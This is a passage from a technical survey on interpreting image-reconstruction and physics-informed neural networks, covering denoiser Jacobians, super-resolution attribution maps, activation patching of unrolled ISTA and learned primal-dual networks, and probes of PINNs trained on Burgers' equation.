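
The filters looked sensible, averaging over smooth areas without crossing edges and widening as noise increased. Their weights summed to one, although some were negative. Mohan and colleagues also found that J preserved only a few of the 1,600 possible patterns in a noisy patch of 40 by 40 pixels and nearly erased the rest. The effective number preserved fell roughly in inverse proportion to the noise level. The patterns preserved at high noise lay almost entirely within those preserved at low noise.

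In denoising, A is the identity matrix, which has no null space, so the camera records even the patterns that the network erases. The network erases them because training has made it treat them as noise. Even an exact formula for the output therefore combines data with learned expectation, since the readings supply y and training determines how J depends on y.

J also leaves out how the network selects a filter. A small bias-free network can compute the larger of two readings as y₂ + ReLU(y₁ − y₂). For readings of (3, 2), the output is 3 and the filter is (1, 0), so the second reading scores zero, even though it would determine the output if it rose to 4. The Shapley values are 2 and 1, because they include the case where the first reading is absent. Mohan and colleagues caution that their analysis is very local, since a small change in the image can switch the network to a different J.

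*DEALing with Image Reconstruction* (2025) builds the filters into the method. Its final step solves a linear system whose matrix depends on the image, so in denoising we can read the weights for each output pixel from that matrix. In the paper's examples, the weights follow the structure around the pixel and spread out where there is little structure.

### Comparing the filters with the best possible ones

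For Gaussian scenes and noise, a well-trained network's Jacobian should equal the fixed matrix that gives the best estimate. Without the blur, the best weights for the earlier pair of pixels (variance 1, correlation 0.9) are 0.73 on a pixel's own reading and 0.23 on its neighbour's when the noise variance is 0.1. When the noise variance is 1, they are 0.37 and 0.28, so the neighbour's reading counts about three-quarters as much as the pixel's own.

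The *Wiener filter* applies this principle to whole images whose statistics are the same everywhere. Mohan and colleagues compared their networks' filters with it by eye, noting that they also widen with noise but, unlike a Wiener filter, adapt to edges. Photographs aren't Gaussian, so a numerical mismatch wouldn't have indicated an error. A stricter test would train the same networks on Gaussian images and compare J with the known matrix entry by entry.

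Some of the right answer is known even for photographs. If the noise is Gaussian with known variance σ², the estimate with the smallest expected squared error is

x̂ = y + σ²∇log p(y),

where p(y) is the probability density of noisy images. Differentiating gives J = I + σ²H, where H holds the second derivatives of log p. Second derivatives don't depend on the order of differentiation, so J must be symmetric. In the best denoiser, pixel 5 therefore influences pixel 9 exactly as strongly as pixel 9 influences pixel 5.

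Mohan and colleagues found that J was approximately symmetric for the patterns their network preserved. Markou (2026), in *Small, Bias-Free, Blind and Convolutional Denoiser*, found that J was far from symmetric in a newer bias-free network for colour images. The size of J − Jᵀ was 0.93 times the size of J, compared with zero for a symmetric matrix and about 1.4 for one with independent random entries. Yet the network cleaned images at least as well as DnCNN, a standard denoiser of similar size. Good denoising performance is therefore weak evidence that a network's filters are close to the best ones. This result comes from a single trained network, and the formula doesn't apply exactly because Markou clipped noisy values to the valid brightness range.

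Markou also shows that f(y) = Jy needs checking in each network. Scaling the input scaled the output by almost exactly the same factor, but including LayerNorm, a common layer type, raised the relative error to about 0.9.

### Attribution maps for super-resolution

*Super-resolution* networks turn a small image into a larger one. The forward model is the rule that shrank the image. If it reduces width and height by a factor of four each, at least fifteen sixteenths of the large image's dimensions are in the null space, and the network has to fill them in using the prior.

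Gu and Dong (2020), in *Interpreting Super-Resolution Networks with Local Attribution Maps*, adapted Integrated Gradients to super-resolution networks. They explain the edges and textures in one 16-by-16 patch of the output rather than its brightness, because the brightness of an output pixel mostly reflects the input pixel at the same location. Their baseline is a blurred copy of the input, and the path from the baseline to the input gradually removes the blur. A straight path from a black image would pass through unnatural images and spread the attribution score over changes in brightness.

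"Interpreting Super-Resolution Networks with Local Attribution Maps" tested 48 networks on 150 images chosen to be difficult. A "diffusion index" measured how widely the attribution scores spread over the input. Networks with a wider spread tended to have a higher PSNR, and the correlation between PSNR and the logarithm of the index was above 0.8. But EDSR and RRDBNet both had a PSNR of 20.96 decibels, although their indices were 3.0 and 13.4. The maps also ignore the sign of each score, so they don't distinguish pixels that improve the reconstructed patch from pixels that make it worse.

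In *Interpreting Low-level Vision Models with Causal Effect Maps*, Hu, Gu and colleagues (2024) addressed this by intervening on the input. They divided each input into 1,024 patches of 8 by 8 pixels and replaced one patch at a time with pieces of other photographs. They degraded the replacements in the same way as the input, so a replacement in a noisy image was also noisy. They measured the change in PSNR within a target region elsewhere in the image. The table gives the average percentage of patches whose original content improved the target, made it worse or had no effect, for two of the networks they tested.

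| Network and task | Improved | Made worse | No effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| RCAN, super-resolution | 31.1 | 21.4 | 47.6 |
| RCAN, denoising | 4.8 | 0.6 | 94.6 |
| RCAN, rain removal | 3.6 | 9.1 | 87.3 |
| SwinIR, super-resolution | 22.9 | 18.8 | 58.4 |
| SwinIR, denoising | 4.9 | 1.8 | 93.3 |
| SwinIR, rain removal | 8.9 | 2.7 | 88.4 |

In one image, the most harmful patch lowered RCAN's score by 3.43 decibels. Adjusting one pixel in that patch to make the target as accurate as possible raised the score by 5.13 decibels. Hu and colleagues traced this sensitivity to layers that average over the whole image.

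Neither paper's main experiments compare the maps with an answer calculated from the forward model. Gu and Dong relate their maps to image quality and inspect examples. Hu and colleagues point out that a second photo collection gave similar results and that their maps resemble Gu and Dong's. But the maps looked completely different when Hu and colleagues took the replacements from the image itself.

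The forward model would help us interpret the attribution maps. The usual shrinking rule calculates each pixel of the small image from a limited neighbourhood, so a distant patch contains no direct measurement of the target. If changing that patch alters the reconstructed target, the cause is probably a learned expectation, such as that windows on the same building look alike. We could confirm this by comparing the network's Jacobian with A†, which also has some weights outside the immediate neighbourhood but includes nothing learned from photographs.

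On this reading, more than half of the patches affected RCAN's super-resolution output because of its prior. The much smaller numbers for denoising also make sense, because the camera has recorded every pixel of the target. But training matters as well as the forward model. When Hu and colleagues trained the same designs on all three tasks together, the networks used mostly nearby patches for super-resolution too, and their scores fell.

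### Brain scans and holograms

Attribution studies of medical images have generally used other kinds of evidence. *BrainWorld* (2026) analyzes a network that fills in hidden regions of brain-activity recordings from the visible ones. Integrated Gradients scores between pairs of regions correlated at 0.51 with how closely the regions' activity is related, and at 0.44 with their physical connections. A network that predicts one region from others should rely on related regions, so these correlations are reasonable evidence about its learned expectations, but they don't test how the network uses the physics of the scanner.

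*SFL-Net* (2026) generates an image of tau, a protein linked to Alzheimer's disease, from several types of MRI scan. It measures the effect of replacing the activations in separate branches of the network. The branch that receives only the T1 scan contributed little on average to some outputs and sometimes made them worse, but T1 data also enter through other branches. The paper therefore does not treat the scores as the share of information each scan provides.

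In *TorchEsegeta*, Chatterjee, Das and colleagues (2021) applied many attribution methods to networks that outline blood vessels in MRI scans. They checked whether the attribution maps changed when they randomised the network's weights, and how well the maps predicted the effect of perturbing the input. These tests help show whether a map describes the network, but they can't separate measured content from reconstructed content because the networks start from a finished image.

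The lost phase in holography creates a different kind of ambiguity. If an instrument records x² and the reading is 9, then x is 3 or −3. Any small change to x changes the reading, so a local analysis finds no null space, even though the sign must come from the prior.

Wang and Lam (2024), in *Deep learning phase recovery*, trained networks to recover both the absorption and the delay of an object from one hologram. A network trained only to reproduce holograms returned images with obvious artefacts, even though holograms calculated from those images matched the originals. A network trained on pairs of holograms and true objects could recover both quantities because the pairs provided the missing information. Agreement with the hologram therefore can't validate either the image or an attribution map.

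### Testing a map by changing the object

With a known forward model A, researchers can test an attribution map directly. They choose an object x and a change δ, such as a small added tumour, and calculate the measurements Ax and A(x + δ). They run the network on both and subtract the outputs. For a small change and a linear A, the network's Jacobian J predicts a difference of JAδ.

Starting from the object ensures that the instrument could produce both measurements. By contrast, deleting readings from a CT scan can create data that no real body would produce. Hu and colleagues' replacement patches come close to the object-based approach because they are degraded pieces of real scenes.

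For the two-pixel network that expects the first pixel to be twice as bright, the test gives:

| Change to the object | Change in the reading | Change in the output | Its null-space part | Correct null-space part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | (2/3, 1/3) | (1/6, −1/6) | (1/2, −1/2) |
| (0, 1) | 1 | (2/3, 1/3) | (1/6, −1/6) | (−1/2, 1/2) |
| (1, −1) | 0 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (1, −1) |
| (2, 1) | 3 | (2, 1) | (1/2, −1/2) | (1/2, −1/2) |

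The Jacobian predicts the change in the output perfectly in every row, so the attribution describes the network accurately. But the reconstruction is correct only in the last row, where δ follows the prior. Testing the network therefore requires comparing its response with δ, because comparing the response with the attribution tests only the attribution.

The matrix JA describes how each output pixel responds to each pixel of the object. For a perfect network it would be the identity matrix, which is impossible if A has a null space. For a method that used only A†, it would be A†A. The difference, JA − A†A, isolates how training changes the response to the object. In this example it is [[1/6, 1/6], [−1/6, −1/6]], so brightening either object pixel by one unit makes the first output pixel 1/6 brighter and the second 1/6 dimmer than they would be with A† alone.

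A real network should be tested with several sizes of δ, because its Jacobian can change when δ is larger. Any noise should be identical in the two measurements, and a diffusion model should start from the same random numbers both times, so that the results differ only because of δ. The tests should include changes that are common in the training data as well as rare ones, because the network would look perfect if judged only by the last row of the table.

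The test is also only as reliable as the forward model, A. *Hologram generation using attention for Fraunhofer diffraction* (Singh, Wojcik and Wilkinson, 2026) compared methods for calculating holograms that project a chosen image. The methods' median scores ranged from 27.7 to 56.5 decibels in an ideal simulation but from only 15.8 to 16.1 on real equipment, because the optics differed from the model. For a real CT scanner, researchers could scan a test object with and without a small insert, and use the recorded change in place of the calculated Aδ.

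## Can circuit-finding methods recover the steps of a known reconstruction algorithm?

Designers build unrolled networks from existing algorithms, so we know some of their steps in advance. We could hide the names of these steps, run a circuit-finding method on the network, and check whether it finds the steps. As of 6 December 2026, no such study seems to have appeared on arXiv. Calculations on a small example suggest that patching can distinguish an unrolled network from one that lacks the steps, but that a search for important parts could discard steps the network performs.

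### The steps of ISTA

The iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm (ISTA) reconstructs objects that are *sparse*, meaning that most of their values are zero. It minimises ½‖Ax − y‖² + λ‖x‖₁ over x, where ‖x‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values in x. Each round has four steps.

| Step | Formula | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Residual | r = Axₖ₋₁ − y | Simulates the measurement of the current estimate and subtracts the real one |
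| Back-projection | b = Aᵀr | Turns the mismatch into an image (in CT, by spreading it over the pixels each ray crossed) |
| Update | u = xₖ₋₁ − ηb | Corrects the estimate, with step size η |
| Threshold | xₖ = S(u) | Moves every value towards zero by ηλ, and sets values smaller than that to zero |

In one line, xₖ = S(xₖ₋₁ − ηAᵀ(Axₖ₋₁ − y)).

Gregor and LeCun unrolled ISTA into a trainable network in 2010, with one layer per round. Hadou, NaderiAlizadeh and Ribeiro, who study this network (LISTA) in *Robust Stochastically-Descending Unrolled Networks* (2023), write its layer in a form equivalent to

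xₖ = S(Bₖy + Cₖxₖ₋₁).

This is exactly ISTA if Bₖ = ηAᵀ and Cₖ = I − ηAᵀA, but training can set both matrices and the thresholds to any values. The design fixes only the order of operations and the use of y in every layer. Even with ISTA's matrices, no activation in LISTA holds the residual Axₖ₋₁ − y, because the network calculates ηAᵀy and (I − ηAᵀA)xₖ₋₁ separately and adds them.

*Learned iterative networks* (Hauptmann and Öktem, 2025) describes several other designs that keep more of the algorithm. One of them, the *learned proximal network*, keeps the residual, the back-projection and the update, and replaces only the threshold with a trained network. That network is not guaranteed to act like a threshold, or like the equivalent step for any other penalty.

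*Algorithm Unrolling* (2019) promoted unrolled networks as interpretable, and *Data-driven Regularization for Inverse Problems* (2026) still credits them with overcoming the lack of interpretability in conventional networks. But Hauptmann and Öktem write that many papers wrongly claim that extra layers bring the output closer to the original algorithm's answer. Without further assumptions, they write, extra layers only increase the network's capacity.

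### Learned filtered back-projection

Filtered back-projection is already a short network:

x̂ = ReLU(AᵀKWy).

W multiplies each reading by its own weight, K filters the readings from each angle, and Aᵀ spreads the results back over the image. For a complete scan, all three have known formulas, so nothing needs to be trained.

In *Learning with Known Operators reduces Maximum Training Error Bounds* (2019), Maier, Syben and colleagues trained W and K for incomplete scans and kept Aᵀ fixed. The trained weights compensated for missing rays and resembled weights that Schäfer and colleagues had found by intuition for the same purpose.

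This comparison is possible because the design removes most of the freedom that ordinary linear networks have to change their layers without changing the product. W must remain a set of separate weights and K must remain a filter, so if K is invertible, the only way to change them while preserving their product is to multiply one by a number and divide the other by it. We can therefore read the weights directly, without a circuit-finding method.

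### Learned primal-dual networks

A learned primal-dual network works on two things in turn: an image x and a set of values h in the same form as the scan data. Each round computes

hₖ = Γₖ(hₖ₋₁, Axₖ₋₁, y)
xₖ = Λₖ(xₖ₋₁, Aᵀhₖ),

where Γₖ and Λₖ are small trained networks. The design remains in use, for example in *Enabling self-supervised learned primal dual with Noise2Inverse* (2026).

If Γₖ returned Axₖ₋₁ − y, then h would be the residual, but the trained Γₖ may compute something else. In the original version, each round also passes five images to the next instead of one, and A acts on a different image from the one that becomes the output. We therefore know where the network applies A, but not whether its input there is an estimate of the object.

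*Learned Primal-dual Reconstruction* compared versions of the algorithm that keep different parts fixed. The researchers trained each version separately on simulated 30-angle scans of random ellipses and tested it on a standard artificial image of a head.

| Version | What the design fixes | Score (decibels) |
|---|---|---|
| Learned PDHG | The form of each update, with the same trained networks in every round | 28.3 |
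| Denoising only | A filtered back-projection at the start, with no further use of A | 32.4 |
| Learned Primal | h is the plain residual | 37.0 |
| Learned Primal-Dual | Only where A and Aᵀ act | 38.3 |

The version closest to the textbook algorithm did worst, worse than even the version that never returned to the measurement. It had far fewer trainable parameters than the best network, so the fixed updates aren't the only possible reason. Learned Primal looks like a good compromise for testing interpretability methods because it guarantees a residual in every round and loses only 1.3 decibels.

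### Patching two rounds of ISTA

Suppose the object and the measurement y are single numbers, with A = 1 and y = 2. The step size is 0.5, the threshold is 0.1 and the starting estimate is 0. The first residual is 0 − 2 = −2. Subtracting half of it from the starting estimate gives 1, and the threshold reduces this to 0.9. The second residual is 0.9 − 2 = −1.1, so the update gives 0.9 + 0.55 = 1.45, and the threshold reduces this to 1.35.

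With y = 4, the estimates are 1.9 and 2.85, and the second residual is −2.1. We run the network on y = 2 again but replace its second residual with −2.1. Under the algorithm, the output should be 0.9 + 1.05 − 0.1 = 1.85. If we copy an unlabelled activation from the y = 4 run into the y = 2 run and get 1.85, that is evidence that the activation is the second residual.

It is not enough evidence, however, because replacing the first residual with its value from the other run, −4, also gives 1.85. The first estimate becomes 1.9, the second residual becomes −0.1, and the final estimate is 1.9 + 0.05 − 0.1. In this one-dimensional example, the two replacements have the same effect on the final estimate for any step size, provided the threshold never sets an estimate to zero. We have to look at the first estimate to tell them apart, because it changes in only one of the two cases.

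We can also patch a single connection, so that a value changes where one later step uses it and stays the same everywhere else.

| What takes its value from the run with y = 4 | Second residual | Final estimate | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −1.1 | 1.35 | 0 |
| First residual | −0.1 | 1.85 | +0.5 |
| Second residual | −2.1 | 1.85 | +0.5 |
| Measurement, in the second residual only | −3.1 | 2.35 | +1 |
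| First estimate, in the second residual only | −0.1 | 0.85 | −0.5 |
| First estimate, in the second update only | −1.1 | 2.35 | +1 |
| Everything | −2.1 | 2.85 | +1.5 |

The first estimate affects the final estimate in two opposing ways. A *skip connection*, which carries the first estimate past the residual directly to the update, raises the final estimate by 1. The connection through the residual lowers it by 0.5. ISTA corrects itself this way, removing half of any disturbance to the estimate in each round.

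### Why a circuit search could miss real steps

Self-correction makes individual steps look unimportant. In a version with ten rounds, changing the measurement from 2 to 4 raises the final estimate by almost exactly 2. But replacing any one of the ten residuals with its value from the other run changes the final estimate by only 0.002. Later rounds correct most of the change from an early replacement, and a late replacement changes little because the residuals in both runs are already close to zero. A search that patched one residual at a time would show a negligible effect for all ten, even though the measurement can affect the output only through them.

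*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) patches connections instead, starting at the output and working backwards. This should do better. Changing the measurement only in the last residual raises the final estimate by 1, and the effect halves with each earlier round. A program that discarded every connection with an effect below 0.01 would keep the last seven of these ten connections. The resulting circuit would show fairly well what determines the output, but it would omit the network's first three rounds. Measuring each patch's effect on the next estimate, as well as the final one, would avoid this.

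*Evaluating Brain-Inspired Modular Training in Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) warns that backup pathways can also hide steps. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) argues that patching a single site can't, in general, establish whether the measured effect can be reused when explaining the rest of the circuit. The ten residuals are an example, since their separate effects add up to 0.02, but replacing the measurement they all depend on changes the output by 2.

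The result also depends on the inputs. With y = 0.1, every ISTA estimate is zero because the threshold removes such small values, and patching in a residual from a run with y = 0.18 leaves the estimates at zero. Sparse objects are mostly zeros, so a search that tested only zero-valued pixels could discard the whole algorithm.

### Scoring the recovered connections

Researchers could score a circuit by *precision*, the share of reported connections that are in the design, and *recall*, the share of the design's connections that the method reports. They can do the same with compiled transformers. If we leave out the starting estimate, which is zero, two rounds of ISTA have ten connections:

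- two from the measurement to the residuals
- six that link residual to back-projection, back-projection to update, and update to threshold in each round
- two from the first estimate, to the second residual and the second update.

A method that reported nine connections, eight of them correct, would have a precision of 89% and a recall of 80%.

These scores are meaningful only if the method could have reported wrong connections. If the method is given the network's wiring, every connection it can choose from belongs to the algorithm, so its precision is 100% whatever it returns. One remedy is to run two reconstruction algorithms in the same layers, shuffle their units together, and ask the method to find the connections that one of them uses. A harder version would also mix the activations in each layer with an invertible matrix, so that no single unit held a residual.

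The design can also be the wrong ground truth for a trained network. If training reduces a step size to zero, that round's back-projection no longer affects the output. A method that leaves it out describes the network correctly but scores lower on recall. Researchers could start with untrained ISTA, then make one part trainable at a time and see when the scores fall. A drop would still need a separate check, because either the method or the ground truth could be wrong.

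### When learned parts take over

Training can change the algorithm in useful ways. *Data-driven Regularization for Inverse Problems* points out that the learned parts can compensate for errors in the forward model, so a trained back-projection may differ from Aᵀ because Aᵀ was slightly wrong. But *Biomedical Image Reconstruction* (2019) warns that as designers let training determine more of the process, the measurement seems to matter less, and the reconstruction may no longer fit it.

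The learned primal-dual network shows signs of such changes. On simulated abdominal scans, its estimates remained very poor until the eighth of ten rounds, when most of the structure appeared, and the last two rounds seemed to sharpen edges. The network also seemed to have filtered very low and very high frequencies out of the values it back-projected. A plain residual involves no such filter, so the trained parts had apparently added a filtering step, somewhat like the one in filtered back-projection.

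Hadou and colleagues provide the clearest evidence. They trained a ten-layer LISTA on small greyscale photographs to reproduce the answers that ordinary ISTA gives after 10,000 iterations. Its final answers were accurate, but the middle layers hardly changed the distance to the correct answer. The results suggest that two layers could have been enough.

Hadou and colleagues then trained the same design but required each layer to reduce the average distance to the answer by at least 5%. The final accuracy was the same, but the estimates now improved gradually. Two equally accurate networks with the same labelled layers had therefore learned different sequences of steps. When they exempted the first layer from the requirement, that layer moved the estimate further from the answer.

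The researchers also trained a five-layer unrolled network to fill in the missing centre of face photographs. Its layers keep a fixed form of data correction, with a learned step size. Unlike the unconstrained LISTA, this network filled the gap gradually with or without the extra requirement.

Hadou and colleagues also tried an intervention close to activation patching. On a small least-squares problem, they added noise to the estimate at the third step. Ordinary gradient descent still reached the answer, but the unrolled network finished further from the answer than it started.

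This result matters for patching because patching often puts a network in a state it never reaches by itself. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* prefers values from another input to zeros or averages for this reason. But our ISTA example paired a first estimate of 0.9 with a second residual of −2.1, which are normal values separately but which no measurement produces together. ISTA's written formula handles the pair correctly, but a learned update was never trained on it. If a learned network failed to return 1.85, the label "residual" could be wrong, or the unusual combination could have caused the failure.

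### A network with the same outputs but no steps

An unconstrained network has no guaranteed steps, even if it gives exactly the same answers. The two rounds of ISTA above compute

0.75 × [ReLU(y − 0.2) − ReLU(−y − 0.2)]

for every y. A network with one hidden layer of two ReLUs can therefore reproduce them perfectly without a residual or an intermediate estimate.

A linear probe would still find the residual. If h is the activation of the first ReLU, the second residual equals −0.5h − 0.2 whenever y is above 0.2, so a regression on such inputs predicts it exactly. For this pair of networks, patching reveals a difference that neither a probe nor the outputs can. Replacing h with its value from the run with y = 4 gives 2.85, whereas patching the second residual in ISTA gives 1.85.

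*A Deep Risk Estimator for Known Operator Learning* (Maier, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar comparison at a realistic size, using two networks that end with the same ReLU. One performs filtered back-projection and trains only W, while the other uses a single dense matrix to turn readings directly into pixels. For an image of 256 by 256 pixels, 90 angles and 256 detectors, W has 23,040 trainable values and the dense matrix has about 1.5 billion.

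The dense matrix generally needed about ten times as many training examples as the network with the built-in steps to reach its best accuracy. At 128 by 128 pixels, it caught up by 2,048 examples and became slightly more accurate. At 256 by 256, the network with the built-in steps stayed more accurate throughout. The dense matrix would make a useful null network. It has nowhere to store filtered readings, so a method that reported a filter followed by a back-projection inside it would be wrong.

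Most unconstrained reconstruction networks have many layers, and training might lead some of them to compute something like a residual, but only examining the particular network could establish this. Size makes the comparison difficult on full scans. Hauptmann and Öktem calculate that the first two layers of AUTOMAP, an unconstrained design, would need about 85 billion trainable values for a 512-by-512 image from 128 angles. A learned iterative network for two-dimensional images needs about 100,000.

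### Related experiments

Other published work has tested parts of the problem. Hu and colleagues intervened by replacing image patches, but they changed only the input and treated the network as a black box. They also mention a study in which Xie and colleagues used a form of Integrated Gradients to identify influential filters inside image-restoration networks. However, a filter's influence alone doesn't show which step of an algorithm it performs.

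Researchers have applied sparse autoencoders to medical images, but apparently not to the networks that reconstruct them. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* (2026) used them on the numerical summaries that general-purpose image models produce from medical images. Ten features recovered 87.8% of the original performance on downstream tasks, and in an evaluation by a separate language model, features matched single concepts. An unrolled network would allow a stricter test, because we can calculate its residual at every layer and check whether the autoencoder's dictionary contains it.

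## Do physics-informed networks represent the terms of the equation they solve?

In a PINN that solves its equation well, a linear probe can read the equation's terms from the last hidden layer, often far more accurately than from comparable networks. It is much less certain that the network uses those terms to produce its answer, partly because PINN training never requires the network to calculate them.

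### How a PINN learns Burgers' equation

Raissi, Perdikaris and Karniadakis (2017), in *Physics Informed Deep Learning (Part I)*, used Burgers' equation as their first example:

u_t + u·u_x = ν·u_xx.

u is the velocity of a fluid at position x and time t, and the subscripts mean derivatives: u_t is the rate at which the velocity changes over time, u_x is its slope in space and u_xx is its curvature. The *advection* term, u·u_x, steepens the wave because fast fluid catches up with slower fluid ahead of it. The *diffusion* term, ν·u_xx, where ν is the viscosity, smooths the wave. In their example, ν is about 0.003 and the fluid starts with velocity −sin(πx) between x = −1 and x = 1. A thin shock forms in the middle at about t = 0.4.

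To compare a PINN's output u with the equation, a program applies the chain rule through the layers and obtains the output's exact derivatives, a technique known as automatic differentiation. It combines them into the *residual*,

f = u_t + u·u_x − ν·u_xx,

which is zero wherever the output satisfies the equation.

A zero residual doesn't guarantee the right solution, because u = 0 everywhere also satisfies the equation. Training therefore minimises the mean squared residual at points throughout the domain plus the mean squared error in the velocity at the start and at the two ends. Raissi and colleagues used 10,000 points for the residual and 100 for the starting and end values. Their network had 3,021 parameters, and its error was 0.067% of the size of the solution.

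An *inverse PINN* also estimates a physical coefficient. *Physics Informed Deep Learning (Part II)* (2017) trained a network on 2,000 values of u and treated the coefficients of the advection and diffusion terms as unknown. Training adjusted both coefficients along with the weights, and recovered the advection coefficient to within 0.10% and the diffusion coefficient (the viscosity) to within 0.47%. With 500 values, the error in the viscosity rose to 14%, but the error in the advection coefficient was 0.13%.

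These coefficients appear only in the residual. If we changed the estimated viscosity after training, every activation and output would stay the same. An accurate estimate is therefore evidence about the network's output, but it doesn't show that any part of the network stores the viscosity.

### Why a small residual says little about the hidden layers

At each small time step, a conventional solver calculates the slope and curvature of u and uses them to find the next u. A trained PINN computes the velocity directly from a position and a time, without calculating a derivative. Unlike an unrolled network, it has no known sequence of steps to look for.

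The derivatives matter only during training. If h is the vector of last-layer activations and w the output weights, then u = w·h up to a constant, so u_xx = w·h_xx. *Staged Depth Training* (Zhang, Sun and Yang, 2026) uses the same chain rule to show that the loss depends on a hidden layer's derivatives as well as its values. But through u_xx, the loss constrains only a weighted sum of the activations' second derivatives, so no activation has to equal u_xx. Exact symmetries, such as reordering the units together with their weights, also leave the residual unchanged.

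The residual doesn't fully determine the output either. Suppose we train a network to satisfy u_x = 1 with u(0) = 0, checking the equation only at x = 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. The solution is u = x, but u = x + c·sin²(4πx) also has the correct slope at all five points for any c, and at x = 0.125 it is wrong by c. *The Ill-Posed Foundations of Physics-Informed Neural Networks and Their Finite-Difference Variants* (Langer, 2026) proves that if a sufficiently wide network can minimise the loss at a finite set of points, infinitely many functions do so, and some are arbitrarily far from the true solution. Drawing new points at every training step, as Patil and colleagues did for PhysSAE, makes such failures less likely, but comparing the output with an independent solution is still the better check.

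Ganguly, Ansumali and Succi (2026), in *Deep Neural Networks as Discrete Dynamical Systems*, trained ten PINNs on Burgers' equation from different random weights. All ten reached nearly the same accuracy, but corresponding hidden weight matrices in two of them had cosine similarities within about 0.02 of zero, which is typical of unrelated matrices. Ganguly et al. take this as evidence that the networks reach the same solution in different ways. That may be true, but two networks that differ only in the order of their units would also score close to zero.

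In another test, Ganguly and colleagues set the viscosity to zero and started the fluid with a sudden step in velocity. All ten networks gave nearly the same wrong answer, so agreement between training runs isn't good evidence that the answer is correct.

Tucny, Durve and Succi (2025), in *Is the end of Insight in sight?*, looked for the physics in the weights of a network that predicts the flow of a thin gas around cylinders. A conventional grid calculation would use matrices with most of their non-zero entries near the diagonal. The weights in the network's first and last deep layers instead followed a bell curve, and the researchers found no trace of the Boltzmann equation, which governs such gases. They doubted that deeper inspection would reveal any order.

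This is weak evidence that the network contains no physics. A histogram of weights ignores their positions, and there is no reason to expect a network's units to be arranged like points on a grid. The network also learned from simulated data and equations for the conservation of mass and momentum, not directly from the Boltzmann equation. *Randomness and signal propagation in physics-informed neural networks (PINNs)* (2025) compared the weights of networks trained on the Burgers equation with random matrices in more detail. Most of the weights' statistics matched those of random matrices, but there were outliers, especially at zero viscosity.

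### Comparing trained networks with null networks

Patil and colleagues looked at activations instead. They trained three PINNs on each of 12 equations, making 36 networks, each with five hidden layers of 128 units. They developed their analysis on six of these equations:

- the heat equation, which smooths out a bump
- Burgers' equation
- the Allen–Cahn equation, in which a material separates into two phases with thin interfaces between them
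- convection at speed 1, which moves a wave along unchanged
- convection at speed 30
- a nonlinear Schrödinger equation, whose solution here is a *soliton*, a pulse that keeps its shape as it travels.

For each equation they chose a few concepts, such as the size of u, its slope and its curvature, and calculated them from exact solutions or conventional numerical ones. They recorded the activations at 20,000 points in space and time, fitted probes and SAEs to 80% of these points, and scored them on the rest. A probe's score was R², the share of a concept's variation that the probe predicted. For an SAE, they took the dictionary direction that best matched the concept. The direction's *activation map* shows how strongly it is active at each point. The SAE's score was the correlation between this map and the concept.

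They repeated everything on 20 null networks for each equation: five untrained networks and the 15 PINNs trained on the other five equations. A concept passed if its score exceeded the 95th percentile of the null scores. With 20 networks, that threshold is close to the highest null score.

| Equation | Error of the PINNs | Concepts passed by an SAE direction | Concepts passed by a probe |
|---|---|---|---|
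| Heat | 0.1% | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Burgers | 12.6% | 2 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Allen–Cahn | 93% | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Convection, speed 1 | 3.2% | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Convection, speed 30 | 98% | 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Schrödinger | 2.3% | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Total | | 13 of 25 | 16 of 25 |

The totals include two equations that the PINNs failed to solve. Without them, the SAEs passed on 8 of 16 concepts and the probes on 13 of 16.

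The heat equation was a poor test because its solution is too smooth to distinguish trained networks from untrained ones. A layer provides 128 smooth functions of position and time, and a regression can combine almost any such set into a broad bump. Probes therefore predicted the heat concepts almost perfectly from every network, including untrained ones. The shock in Burgers' equation is much harder to build from arbitrary smooth functions. A probe on the trained network predicted the steepness of the wave with an R² of 0.85, compared with 0.43 for the null networks.

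A common alternative is to shuffle the concept's values among the points and check that the probe does worse. Shuffling turns a smooth field into noise, which smooth activations can't predict, so any smooth concept passes. All the concepts passed such a test easily, including those that untrained networks encode as well as trained ones.

### What the failed networks encode

Patil and colleagues kept the failed PINNs to see how they differed from the successful ones. In the Allen–Cahn networks, a probe predicted the slope of the true solution with an R² of 0.32, below the null score of 0.53. The probe also scored below the null on a sharper version of Burgers' equation (0.54 compared with 0.82), where the PINNs had an error of 30%.

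The convection networks at speed 30 passed most of their tests only because the null scores were close to zero. Probes predicted just 16–20% of the variation in the solution's value, size and slope. One SAE direction encoded time, which is one of the network's inputs, although it appeared to track x − 30t, the coordinate that moves with the wave. Over this domain, x varies by 2 and 30t by 30, so x − 30t has a correlation of about −0.998 with time alone. With the effect of time removed, the direction's correlation with x − 30t was −0.04.

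They suggest using this analysis to diagnose what a PINN has learned. The analysis can describe a failure, but computing the concepts requires an independent solution to the equation, and comparing that solution with the network's output would already reveal the failure.

### The preregistered test

The development results could reflect choices the researchers made while looking at the data. They therefore wrote five predictions and the scoring rules into their code, and stored a timestamped record before training any network on the remaining equations. Three of these equations tested the main claim, that a PINN encodes the terms of its own equation: Burgers' equation starting from a single bump; modified Burgers, which has the advection term u²·u_x; and advection–diffusion, which moves a front at constant speed while smoothing it.

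They chose these because sharp features form or spread in them. In a front that travels without changing shape, each value of u always comes with the same slope, so a network that gives u correctly would pass the test almost automatically.

All five predictions held, and 23 of the 24 individual checks passed. The table shows how well probes predicted each term. The last column comes from a later check, in which the researchers tried to predict the terms from a cubic polynomial in x, t and the network's output.

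| Equation and term | Layer 3 | Layer 5 | Null networks, layer 5 | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burgers, advection | 0.39 | 0.99 | 0.56 | 0.84 |
| Burgers, diffusion | 0.08 | 0.99 | 0.15 | 0.36 |
| Modified Burgers, advection | 0.41 | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Modified Burgers, diffusion | 0.19 | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Advection–diffusion, advection | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| Advection–diffusion, diffusion | 0.28 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 0.70 |

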